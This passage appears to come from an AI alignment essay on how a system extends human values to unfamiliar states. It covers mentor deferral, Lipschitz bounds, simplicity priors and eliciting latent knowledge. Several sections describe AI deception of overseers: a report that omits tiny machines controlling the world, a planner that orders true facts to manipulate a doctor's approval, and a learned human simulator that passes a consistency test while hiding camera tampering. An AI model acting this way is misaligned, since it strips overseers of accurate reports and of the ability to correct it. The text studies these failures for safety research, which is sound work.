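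Both papers compare the agent only with its mentor. If the doctor would choose plan B for every patient, an agent that does the same has no regret, however bad plan B is. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds without one, and the agent is guaranteed no better odds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. There may be no such mentor for some uncovered states.

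The method also gives the mentor no way to answer "I don't know". Suppose a patient already has an organ that is nine-tenths synthetic, and the planner asks a doctor how to treat him. The doctor has to choose a treatment, and the planner records her guess as it would an expert judgement. It then applies her answer to similar patients without asking again.

Local generalization may also fail. If the doctor is guessing, the treatment she chose for one patient may be dangerous for another who looks almost the same. The measured distance can also leave out the feature that matters, as with the mirrored dog. In the X-ray example, if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, a suitable encoding has to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The distance check can't protect the patient until somebody knows about the abrupt change or a detector finds it.

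### A mentor who guides exploration

An agent can instead ask a human when an answer would teach it the most. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, first show why it should not explore alone. They consider agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to approach the highest possible reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, it is then either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to reach the states in which it would be destroyed.

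Their alternative, Mentee, lets a mentor do the exploring. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies, and calculates how much it expects those probabilities to change if the mentor takes over for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to defer. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

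Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps and received more reward than both the mentor and three agents that explored alone.

When Mentee acts on its own, it chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward, even if the mentor has never done anything like it. The agents in the two papers on asking for help act alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. Mentee's freedom lets it outperform its mentor, but it also limits the guarantee, which says only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. Mentee also needs to observe a reward at every step, and nobody can supply one for plan B without first deciding what plan B is worth.

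Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. If the planner asks the doctor what she would do, she will probably choose plan A, since she has never considered replacing nine-tenths of an organ, but if it asks her to approve plan B, she may say yes. Demonstrations are therefore safer than approvals here, but a planner that only copies demonstrations never benefits from plans that people would not have thought of.

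### Asking too late

An early experiment shows how hard it can be for an agent to ask for help at the right time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralization. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor.

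Five rules made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All of them improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a neural version of the sphere-fitting method from one-class classification, to detect unusual observations. This worked better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene. But asking at random did about as well as the best of these methods, and significantly better than the rules based on uncertainty about actions.

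To find out what had gone wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test game itself to decide when to request help. The system given the raw images requested help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system given only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 per cent without it, because it had learned to do so near ledges. The agent's representation apparently did not contain the coin, since running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward.

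This was a small agent in a simple game, so the result provides little evidence about how often current systems would fail this way. But several of the far more capable language models in AgentAbstain also noticed problems too late. A medical planner trained only on x might similarly fail to represent m, and would then have no reason to ask about plan B until after the operation.

### What a human can judge about an uncovered state

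Even if the planner asks in time, the doctor may not be able to say what life with a nine-tenths synthetic organ is worth, because she has no experience of it. She can still judge many of its consequences. If the planner predicts that the patient will work, sleep well and need no further operations, she can judge those outcomes because they are familiar. She can also say whether she would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of being wrong, and whether the decision could wait. A planner should ask such questions first, because the doctor's answers are more reliable than a single score for the whole state.

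The human's answers are still only as good as the planner's predictions. A planner trained on human answers may be an evaluation simulator, which outputs only what the human would believe anyway.

The role of the doctor's answer also depends on whether plan B already has a value. If it has one that is unknown, her approval is evidence about it, and e is the chance that this evidence misleads. If the value doesn't exist until somebody decides it, there is no fact for her to get wrong. It then matters who has the authority to decide, and for a single operation this is surely the patient more than the doctor. Deferral handles this case better than any method that has the AI infer the answer, because the AI needs someone to decide.

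### The tiny machines

A thought experiment from alignment research shows how badly wrong such questions could go. An AI's plan involves machines so small that human concepts leave them out. The machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers built from them control the future, but in human terms the resulting state looks fine and people seem to be in control. If somebody asks "Are we in control?", the AI may truthfully translate the state into human concepts and answer yes, because the translation omits the machines. People who ask whether they are free to think things through as they wish may also get the wrong answer if the machines are manipulating their thinking.

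One tentative response is for present-day humans to leave judgment of the machines to their future selves. The AI should keep people safe, protect their ability to deliberate, keep as many options open as possible and eventually do what they ask. If their deliberation goes well, people will later learn about the machines and can then decide whether they were really in control.

This requires the AI to recognize threats to deliberation, but people can describe what they want from deliberation in terms they already have. Suppose the machines slightly change events in people's brains that everybody thought were random, so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. People would object if they learned that these events systematically favour paperclips, even if they didn't understand how the machines change them. More generally, on this response, events we cannot understand are a problem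 only if they have consequences we can understand.

An AI that deliberately causes a harm that takes decades to appear, or could prevent it, must be reasoning about the distant future in some way, even if it predicts only the next few weeks. People can ask about that reasoning. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand why they will produce the harm or simulate what they compute. In both cases it has knowledge that it could translate into human terms. Getting it to do so honestly may be very difficult, but not because the concepts are missing.

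This seems fairly convincing for questions of power and control, but less so for harms that matter in themselves. Deferring to the future preserves later choices but does not prevent harm in the meantime. If the machines could suffer, people might be horrified to learn of it fifty years later. They would understand the harm perfectly well once they knew about it, but their decision to stop would not undo it.

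### The price of waiting

The medical planner can also put off the decision until more is known. Suppose plan B will still be available in a year, a year of research would show whether it is good, and the patient will live for ten more years. He can have plan A now and switch if the research favours B. On average this yields one year at 6 and nine years at 7.5, or 73.5 in total. Asking the doctor today yields 75 − 30e if asking has no downside, where e is the probability that she would approve B if it were bad. Waiting is better if e is more than 5 per cent.

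This calculation assumes that choosing plan A leaves plan B available. If the organ is about to fail, the patient can't wait a year. Somebody also has to try the treatment, perhaps volunteers who start with a synthetic fraction of 0.3, because nobody will learn anything if everyone waits.

For a whole society, the proposal explicitly assumes that people otherwise remain competitive with their AI. While they deliberate, somebody else may use the tiny machines without hesitation. Suppose a cautious group and a reckless group start with equal resources, and the cautious group's resources grow by 7 per cent a year and the reckless group's by 10 per cent. After 50 years the cautious group's share of the total has fallen from a half to a fifth, so although it can still decide what it wants, its decision covers much less of the world.

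Deferral to future deliberation does better here than refusing every uncovered plan. It allows an AI to use tiny machines as a means, such as defending people against others who have them, as long as the machines preserve human deliberation and options. The AI needs to know only how the machines will affect people's later choices, and it can leave the machines' ultimate value open. But every such use makes people more dependent on the AI's account of what the machines are doing. If that account is wrong, people may lose the ability to correct it. A cautious group might therefore have to choose between falling behind and relying on reports it cannot check.

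### When deliberation itself changes

The proposal also assumes that later deliberation deserves trust. In the paperclip example, people have a standard for detecting interference, because the events should have been random, but they could not easily detect it alone. They would first have to think of testing for paperclips. If the machines raise the chance that an event favours paperclips from 50 to 51 per cent, the excess would then take about 10,000 events to reach two standard deviations. An AI that caused the bias already knows what to look for, so the proposal depends on getting that knowledge from it.

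Ordinary influences have no such standard. The planner's explanation of plan B is supposed to change the doctor's mind. But if the planner knows her well enough, it can present true facts in an order that may lead her to approve a plan she would have rejected had she heard them in another order. Neither conversation has to contain a lie or anything that looks random. The mathematical guarantees also do not cover an agent that changes what its mentor would say, because both papers on asking for help fix the mentor's policy in advance.

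Deliberation may itself lead people into states that human concepts do not cover. Human concepts of a fair discussion developed among people with ordinary memories who argue at ordinary speed. If most people used a drug that doubled their memory, or discussed everything through AI assistants, it might be unclear whether the old concept of thinking freely still applied. Asking them would not settle this, because their answer would come from the thinking in question. People could reduce the risk by approving such changes one at a time, while enough people without the change remain to object, although approved changes can add up to a large one, as they do with whitelisting.

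### Interpreting feedback from mistaken evaluators

Where people do give answers, an AI can learn more from them by considering what they believed when they answered. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, formalize this idea. In their model, a person cares about certain features of events, and each feature ω has a weight R(ω). The value of a course of events ξ is

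G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω),

where the sum runs over all features and λ(ξ, ω) is how strongly ω is really present. Lang and Forré call λ the person's ontology. The person may be unable to work out λ, and instead sees an observation o and forms a belief ε(o, ω) about each feature. The feedback is therefore

F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω).

An AI that knows λ and ε can solve the second equation for the weights and use them in the first. Some ambiguity may remain, because some changes to the weights may change G without changing any of the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible course of events are a linear combination of the features the person believed in for some observations. This can hold even if the person is wrong about individual observations.

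In one of their examples, a person rates computer code by four features, one of which is whether it contains a security flaw. She sees four pieces of code and misses a flaw in one of them. Because she believes none of the four has a flaw, her ratings are the same whatever weight she gives to flaws. An AI that fits these ratings may conclude that flaws are good. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that she notices fixes this. Her rating of it lets the AI work out the weight she gives to flaws, and the piece she misjudged no longer misleads the AI, because the AI knows what she believed about it.

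The same method can separate the three value functions for the medical planner. Suppose the doctor's value is a weighted sum of three features: x, x · max(0, m − 0.2), and a third that equals x if m is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The weights are (1, 0, 0) for U1, (1, 0, −1) for U2, and (1, −1, 0) for U3.

| Case the doctor judges | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
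| Plan A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plan B | 9 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Plan B, if she believes m = 0.3 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Her scores for plans A, C and B would determine all three weights. But suppose she misreads the report on plan B, believes that its synthetic fraction is 0.3 and gives it a 9. An AI that ignores her mistake would conclude that the third weight is 0 and choose plan B. An AI that models her beliefs would recognize that she has said nothing about fractions above 0.5, so it would still have to ask her.

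This helps most with states whose obvious human counterpart leaves something out. The owner of the mirrored dog cares whether it can live on ordinary food, and she wrongly believes that it can. Lang and Forré's method attributes her approval to the healthy dog she had in mind, so the AI does not learn that she likes mirrored dogs. But the method recovers weights only for features in the person's ontology. If a state differs from everything she knows in a way that none of her features describes, the formula gives that difference no weight. This follows from how the model defines value, so it isn't evidence that the difference is unimportant.

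In practice, nobody has a complete list of a person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that an AI can use a larger model instead, if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the person's true model allows. The larger model may leave more ambiguity about the person's values, but if it leaves none, the inferred values are correct. They suggest building such a model from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data. They base this on research that found simple linear maps can turn the internal states of language models into features that people understand. Their work is theoretical, and this proposal is preliminary.

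### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

The safety of deferral depends on the human's judgment. If the doctor wrongly approves plan B, the outcome can be as bad as if the planner had chosen B without asking, so in the worst case asking is less safe than refusing B. Asking is much safer when the doctor can postpone the decision and plan A remains available in the meantime.

Asking also reduces performance less than refusing does. A planner that asks gets an organ function of 9 about half the time and 6 otherwise, so it averages about 1.5 points less than a planner that always chooses B. A planner that always chooses A gets 3 points less. A careless doctor narrows the 1.5-point gap by approving plan B even when it is bad, because the bad plan B also has an organ function of 9. Hospitals that compete on measured organ function would therefore have a reason to prefer doctors who approve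 too much.

The number of questions people can answer may be a more serious limit. A doctor who spends five minutes on each question can answer 96 in an eight-hour day. That may be enough for a surgical planner, but an AI that makes thousands of unfamiliar decisions an hour would have to reuse earlier answers for most of them. It would then depend on a measure of which states are alike.

Deferral can be more faithful than the alternatives discussed so far, because the judgement comes from a person whose values are at stake. But her answer today may differ from both what she meant by "healthy" before the question arose and what she would endorse after meeting a patient who had plan B. If the doctor and the patient disagree, the planner also has to know whose answer counts, and it cannot work that out from their answers alone.

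## Extending values by continuity

A doctor's verdict on plan C is easier to guess than her verdict on plan B, because plan C's patient is much more like the patients she knows. If a planner assumes that similar states have similar values, it can estimate a range of possible values for each uncovered state without asking her. The range is narrow near the covered region and wider farther away.

### Lipschitz bounds

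The assumption needs a distance d(s, t) between states and a limit L on how much the value can change per unit of distance:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ L · d(s, t).

L is a Lipschitz bound, and a function that obeys it for every pair of states is L-Lipschitz. The local generalization assumption in the work on asking a mentor for help sets the same kind of limit.

Each covered state a limits the value of every other state s. V(s) cannot be lower than U(a) − L · d(s, a), or higher than U(a) + L · d(s, a), where U(a) is the transferred value of a. Taking the tightest of these limits gives two extensions:

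V_low(s) = max over covered a of [U(a) − L · d(s, a)]

V_high(s) = min over covered a of [U(a) + L · d(s, a)]

Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney published these formulas in 1934. If the transferred values are L-Lipschitz, both functions match them on the covered region and satisfy the bound everywhere. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau recall in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) that every other L-Lipschitz extension lies between the two, and that the gap between them is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest covered state.

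For the medical planner, let the distance between two patients be |Δx| + |Δm|. Covered patients who differ by 1 in organ function differ by 1 in value, so L must be at least 1. The covered patient nearest to plan B, with x = 9 and m = 0.2, is 0.7 away from it, so its value lies between 9 − 0.7L and 9 + 0.7L. Plan C is 0.1 from a covered patient, so its value lies between 8 − 0.1L and 8 + 0.1L.

| L | Plan A | Plan B, at least | Plan C, at least | Highest guaranteed value |
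|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 7.9 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.7 | C |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |
| 25 | 6 | −8.5 | 5.5 | A |

Plan C is certain to beat plan A for any L below 20, which means that replacing another tenth of the organ cannot lower the value by as much as 2 points. Plan B is certain to beat plan A only if L is below about 4.3, which means that replacing another seven-tenths cannot lower the value by as much as 3 points.

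### Where L comes from

The covered patients show only that L is at least 1, and this bound comes entirely from differences in x. Their values do not change with m, so they put no upper limit on how fast the value could fall once m passes 0.2. The choice between the plans therefore depends on an assumed value of L.

Estimating L from the data tends to make it too small, because a sample contains only some of the possible slopes. Sanjuan and colleagues, who predict the farrowing rates of sows, fit L together with the values and add a penalty for a large L. This is reasonable when the data are noisy. But the same procedure would give the medical planner an L of at most 1, and with L = 1 the planner chooses plan B.

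Choosing L also rules out some candidate value functions. U1 needs only L = 1. For a patient with x = 10, U3 falls by as much as 10 points per unit of m, so it needs L = 10. U2 drops to 0 as soon as m passes 0.5, and no finite L allows that. A planner that assumes L = 4 therefore rules out U2 and U3 without evidence against either.

To get a single number instead of a range, the planner could average the lowest and highest extensions. This average is also L-Lipschitz, but here it equals x for every patient, whatever L is, so using it is the same as using U1.

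A stricter assumption limits how fast the slope can change. Since the value does not change with m in the covered region, its slope in m is 0 at m = 0.2. If the slope can change by at most M per unit, plan B is worth at least 9 − 0.245M and plan C at least 8 − 0.005M. Plan B is therefore better than plan A if M is below about 12, and plan C is better than plan A if M is below 400. Nothing about the covered patients sets an upper limit on M either. This assumption excludes U3 for every M because the slope of U3 changes abruptly at m = 0.2.

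Doctors may be able to supply a limit that the data do not provide. A doctor who cannot say what plan C is worth might still be confident that replacing another tenth of an organ could not reduce the value by 2 points. That would be enough for the planner to prefer C to A. She has much less basis for a similar claim about plan B.

### How the distance measure affects the result

The planner could also record m as a percentage. Plan B is then 70 units from the nearest covered patient and plan C is 10 units away. L must still be at least 1 because of x, so the guaranteed values are at most −61 for B and −2 for C, and the planner chooses plan A for every L. The patients and the doctors' judgements have not changed. A separate bound for m could fix this, but somebody would have to choose it, because the covered patients do not determine it.

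Other scales change the relative distances too. Suppose a doctor thinks that losing the last of the living tissue matters more than losing the first, so the planner counts how many times the living share halves. Going from 0.8 to plan B's 0.1 takes three halvings, while going to plan C's 0.7 takes about 0.19 of a halving. Plan B's guaranteed value becomes 9 − 3L, which is never above 6, and plan C still beats plan A if L is below about 10. No permitted L makes plan B certain to beat plan A, because this scale reflects the doctor's view of living tissue.

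The distance could instead be learned from data. Sanjuan and colleagues give each feature a weight and choose the weights that predict best. Some weights may be 0, and states that differ only in those features are then at distance 0 and must have the same value. For the medical planner, m never helps to predict a covered patient's value, so this procedure would probably give m a weight of 0. The distance from plan B to a covered patient would then be 0, and both extensions would give B exactly 9.

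*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines extrapolation uncertainty as the largest disagreement, within a distance δ of the training data, among models that agree on all of those data. It is 0 at δ = 0 and never shrinks as δ grows. For U1, U2 and U3, it rises to 3 points at δ = 0.3 and jumps to 10 just beyond that, where U2 drops to 0.

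Cen and colleagues randomly alter each input before the model uses it, and prove that the uncertainty vanishes if every unfamiliar input gets the same distribution of altered versions as some familiar one. The planner could meet this condition by replacing plan B's patient with the covered patient who has m = 0.2. All three functions would then return 9, but only because the planner had discarded m, so their agreement would not be evidence that plan B is worth 9.

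Adding features causes the opposite problem, as it did for conservative concepts. If a new patient differs from the nearest covered patient by 0.05 on each of 100 features, the total distance is 5. With L = 1 and an organ function of 9, the planner could guarantee only a value of 4. The planner needs to leave out the irrelevant features, which again requires knowing what people care about. For example, the mirror-imaged dog is very close to an ordinary dog when distance is measured by shape, but very far when it is measured by what the dog can eat.

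### Values that jump

Some values may change abruptly however carefully one measures the distance between bodies. A patient's body changes very little in the minute he dies, but most people would say the value of his state falls enormously. Comparing the two bodies' predicted futures helps, since only one of them will wake up tomorrow.

Loss of identity is harder to handle this way. Suppose a treatment for memory loss gradually replaces a man's memories with somebody else's. He will be healthy and able to work afterwards, so his future looks good on most measures. But at some point his family may say that he is gone. People disagree about whether there is such a point or only a gradual loss, and a planner with a Lipschitz bound assumes the loss is gradual.

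Jumps also occur in ordinary judgements of text. For example, a single wrong sign can ruin a proof. Developers train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) explains that people often clearly prefer one of two responses even when the network represents them similarly. The usual training method changes the network less for such pairs than for dissimilar pairs with equally large errors, so the network learns less from small differences that matter to people.

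Reward models' scores can also change abruptly where people's judgements do not. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed prompts and responses in ways that should leave the preferred response the same, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. Changing only the format of the final answers to mathematical problems could lower a model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

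Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, a way of imposing continuity. On a set of difficult chat questions, the changes now reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6. But accuracy on the unchanged questions fell from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate than the old one even after the changes, at 73.1 per cent compared with 75.3. Continuity can therefore make a model more consistent without improving its judgements.

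### Chains of small steps

Small differences can add up even if there are no jumps. Suppose each additional hundredth of synthetic tissue lowers the value by a tenth of a point. A doctor comparing two neighbouring patients would not notice the difference and might call them equally healthy. But the value falls from 9 to 2 over the 70 such steps from m = 0.2 to plan B.

The Lipschitz formulas allow for this because they measure the whole distance from a state the doctors have judged. Treating each extended verdict as settled, as in the iteration argument, is a mistake. The patient with m = 0.21 would then be rated as healthy as the one with m = 0.2, the next patient as healthy as the one before, and so on until plan B's patient gets a 9.

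The value inferred for the same patient can depend on where the chain starts. Suppose doctors also know a patient with x = 9 and m = 1, whose organ a machine has completely replaced. They value his state at 3 because he is on life support. Small steps down from m = 1 lead to plan B and a value of 3, while small steps up from m = 0.2 lead to a value of 9.

The ship of Theseus puzzle has the same structure. If sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, each replacement seems to leave them with the same ship. But if somebody saves the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them, that also seems to be the original. Following small changes leads to two ships, which cannot both be the original.

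A Lipschitz extension avoids this contradiction because it lets each small step change the value slightly. It can also combine the two starting points. The patient on the machine is 0.8 from a covered patient whose state is worth 6 points more, so L must now be at least 7.5. With L = 7.5, the only possible value for plan B is 3.75. With L = 10, its value lies between 2 and 4, and plan B is certainly worse than A for any L below 30. Continuity gives these much stronger results only when an unknown state has known neighbours in several directions.

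### A continuous concept map

One proposal in alignment research applies continuity to the concept map instead of the values. Suppose an AI has to report whether there is a cat in a room, using video from a camera there. The intended map translates the AI's state directly, so it outputs "hacked camera" when the AI's state is one in which someone has hacked the camera. An indirect map, like the evaluation simulator, outputs what a person watching the video would conclude, so it outputs "cat" for a convincing fake video of a cat.

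Training on examples without tampering cannot distinguish these maps, but they treat neighbouring states differently. If the hacker makes a small mistake and the edge of the fake recording becomes visible, a person will notice the hack. This small change switches the indirect map's translation from "cat" to "hacked camera". The intended map gives "hacked camera" in both cases, so requiring nearby states to have nearby translations would favour it.

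But it is unclear what counts as nearby inside an AI's model. Counting how many bits of the internal state change might work for some models and fail for others. The proposal therefore uses transformations that people can describe in ordinary language, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left". For each transformation t, it requires

φ(g(t, s)) = h(t, φ(s)),

where φ is the concept map, g applies the transformation to the AI's state s, and h applies it to the human's. The indirect map should fail this test. If there is a real cat, turning the camera shifts the cat in the picture, while a fixed recording stays the same.

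The researcher who suggested this found it appealing but could not make it work, because the AI must also learn g. People cannot label changes in the AI's internal states, and the easiest way to learn these changes may be through the indirect map. The learned g would then turn the camera by choosing a state in which the fake recording shifts too. A person watching the video would see what she expected, the equation would hold, and the indirect map would pass the test.

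The equation has the same form as the validity test for concept maps, which uses the AI's own predictions of what happens after an action. It may therefore be more useful for transformations that the AI can already simulate as actions, although somebody still has to match each action to its description. Even a perfect map would leave plan B unresolved, because the AI can calculate the result of "surgeons replace another tenth of the organ", but the doctor's model has no settled result to compare it with beyond m = 0.2.

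### Reward models far from their training data

Reward models offer some evidence about how reliable learned values are in unfamiliar cases. As a language model trains against a reward model, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows the effect of this shift in a simple task where each action is a point on a plane. The reward model ranked pairs of actions accurately near its training data, but its accuracy fell quickly as the agent moved away from that data. The agent's true reward rose at first and then fell.

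Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current agent is more likely to produce. In a summarization test with a small language model, this raised the share of summaries that a larger reward model judged better than a reference summary from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. The method works only if the old data include some cases like the new ones. No covered patient has m = 0.9, so reweighting the covered patients would not show what plan B is worth. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on a reward model's error away from its training data, but the bound has the same restriction.

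Other experiments track reward quality over training steps, which are only a rough substitute for distance. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions scored highest on an unfamiliar test, at 31.2 per cent, around step 240. The score then declined while the proxy for quality kept rising, to 72 per cent. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such decline over 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, even as the model's answers changed. This run was shorter and used questions with an answer key. It shows that drift does not always make a reward model unreliable, but not that a reward would stay reliable for states nobody can grade.

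*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used a reward model's internal representation to measure how far responses were from the average of a sample of the model's training examples. More cautious training produced responses closer to this average, but a group of reward models disagreed more about them. Disagreement is only indirect evidence of error, and a response can be close to the average without being close to any single example. Still, the result suggests that distance inside a network may be a poor measure of how far to trust the network.

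Image recognition provides a clearer curve. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) placed objects on backgrounds increasingly unrelated to them. All 35 models became steadily less accurate, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most similar and most dissimilar backgrounds. But researchers can measure this accuracy because people know what the object is in every image. To draw such a curve for the value of synthetic organs, we would first have to know the values at m = 0.9.

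### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

If L and the distance are right, a planner that chooses the plan with the highest guaranteed value will get at least 6. This guarantee no longer holds if L is wrong. For example, a planner that assumes L = 1.5 chooses plan B because it seems to be worth at least 7.95. If L is actually 20, plan B could be worth −5, while plan C would still be worth at least 6. Small extensions are therefore much safer than large ones, even when nobody knows L exactly.

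For any L between about 1.7 and 20, the planner chooses plan C and loses 1 point of organ function instead of 3. After the operation, doctors can examine the patient and judge the result. If such judgements come to cover patients up to m = 0.3, plan B will be only 0.6 from a covered patient and certain to beat A for any L below 5. This process can recover good plans, and its later steps rest on new human judgements, but it is slow and may never reach a good state that lies beyond a stretch of bad ones.

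The lowest extension works like a penalty for leaving familiar states. *DistAL* (2026) trains robots with a similar penalty, giving them less reward the farther their camera images are from the training data. It warns that a robot may have to enter unfamiliar states to recover from a mistake, and that it could avoid the penalty by staying in familiar early states without finishing its task. The method therefore keeps a large separate penalty for failure. If L is too high, the medical planner could likewise let an organ fail, as a planner that refuses every uncovered plan may do.

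Continuity represents a doctor's values well if her doubts grow gradually. She would accept plan C almost without hesitation and become more reluctant as m rises, which matches how the guaranteed values change. But if her judgement is U2, continuity misrepresents her values, because a planner that assumes L = 10 would give plan B at least 2 points when she would give it none.

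## Extending values by simplicity

Continuity cannot separate U1 from U2 without a limit on how fast values may change. A planner could avoid choosing such a limit by favouring the value function with the shortest description. This would be U1, which is just x, while U2 adds a condition on m and U3 adds a correction. Scientists similarly prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, a habit known as Occam's razor.

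### A prior that favours short descriptions

Suppose the planner gives a function that takes L bits to describe a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves the probability. The covered patients fit all the candidates equally well, so the planner keeps these odds however many patients it sees. If U2 takes k bits more than U1, and the planner considers only these two, then U1 is 2^k times as probable as U2. Plan B is worth 9 under U1 and 0 under U2, so its expected value is

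9 · 2^k / (2^k + 1).

| k | Probability of U1 | Expected value of plan B | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 3 | A | C |
| 1 | 2/3 | 6 | tie | C |
| 3 | 8/9 | 8 | B | B and C tie |
| 5 | 32/33 | 8.7 | B | B |

Plan C is worth 8 under both functions, so B is better only when k is greater than 3. A planner that used only the most probable function would choose B for any positive k, even when U2 has a one-in-three chance of being right.

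Considering more functions creates another difficulty, because some functions agree with the doctors on every covered patient but give plan B an enormous value. These functions can still be simple, since a short expression can name an enormous number. Suppose a function that values plan B at −10¹⁰⁰ takes 50 bits more than U1. It is about 10¹⁵ times less probable than U1, yet it lowers the expected value of plan B by about 10⁸⁵. A function that values plan B at 10¹⁰⁰ can raise it by a similar amount, so the total depends on which of these functions is easier to write down. The planner needs a cap on values to get a sensible average, and it cannot derive one from the covered patients.

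### The choice of language

The number k depends on the language in which the planner describes its functions. In a language built on x and m, the condition in U2 might take 3 bits, which makes plan B worth 8. Now suppose the patients and the doctors' judgements stay the same, but the planner's model stores y, the function of a mostly living organ, and w, the function of a mostly synthetic one. For a patient with m ≤ 0.5, y equals x and w is 0, and for all others y is 0 and w equals x. In this language U2 is y, and U1 is y + w. If the added term takes 1 bit, k is −1, plan B is worth 3, and the planner prefers plan A to it.

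Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. The constant can be arbitrarily large, but in ordinary prediction it matters less as data accumulate. If every observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under its rival, a hundred observations offset a description that is 100 bits longer, and any more make the true theory more probable than its rival. But no covered patient is more likely under U1 than under U2, so observing more of them does not offset any of the extra length of U1's description.

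Learning theory offers a different argument for short descriptions. Suppose a learner fixes its language in advance and finds a rule of L bits that makes no mistakes on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.17 per cent for a 20-bit rule and 0.19 per cent for a 23-bit one. If U1 and U2 have these lengths, both have strong guarantees for patients like the covered ones, but neither guarantee applies to plan B.

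Philosophers disagree about whether such results justify preferring simple hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann argued that equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms could favour the most complex hypotheses. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that his analysis leaves out elements of the theory that exclude such algorithms. But they too see Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, which does not give a reason to think the simplest hypothesis is true.

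### Naturalness as a reason to privilege one language

The philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities in the world. On his view, a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This would privilege one language, in which "green" has a shorter definition than "grue". Lewis applied the idea to desires as well. He thought we should interpret a man as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

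This principle rules out absurd extensions, but U2 is not absurd. Living and synthetic organs differ in what they are made of and how they grow, so a boundary between them may be quite natural. Definitions of "organ function" and "living tissue" in terms of mass and charge would both be immensely long, and nobody can calculate whether U2 would be 3 bits longer than U1 or 1 bit shorter.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more practical way to favour one language over others. It holds that many different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. The natural latents theorem is one attempt to make this precise. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) cites evidence that neural networks of different sizes develop similar internal structures, but also cites work that questions this.

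If the hypothesis is true, a doctor and an AI will describe most familiar things in similar languages, and k will be similar for both. But the hypothesis is about which concepts are useful for prediction, and it doesn't determine which of those concepts people value. "Organ function" and "living tissue" could both be useful, and the doctor might care about either. People also care about boundaries that don't match any sharp change in the world, as when the law treats a girl as an adult from the day she turns 18.

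### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even when a question has a clear answer, the simplest extension of people's past answers may be the wrong one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. As in the iteration argument, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people train a reporter to answer questions, using cases where they are confident of the answer. The reporter should reveal when a sequence would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the replacement or tampering, since it correctly forecasts the misleading video.

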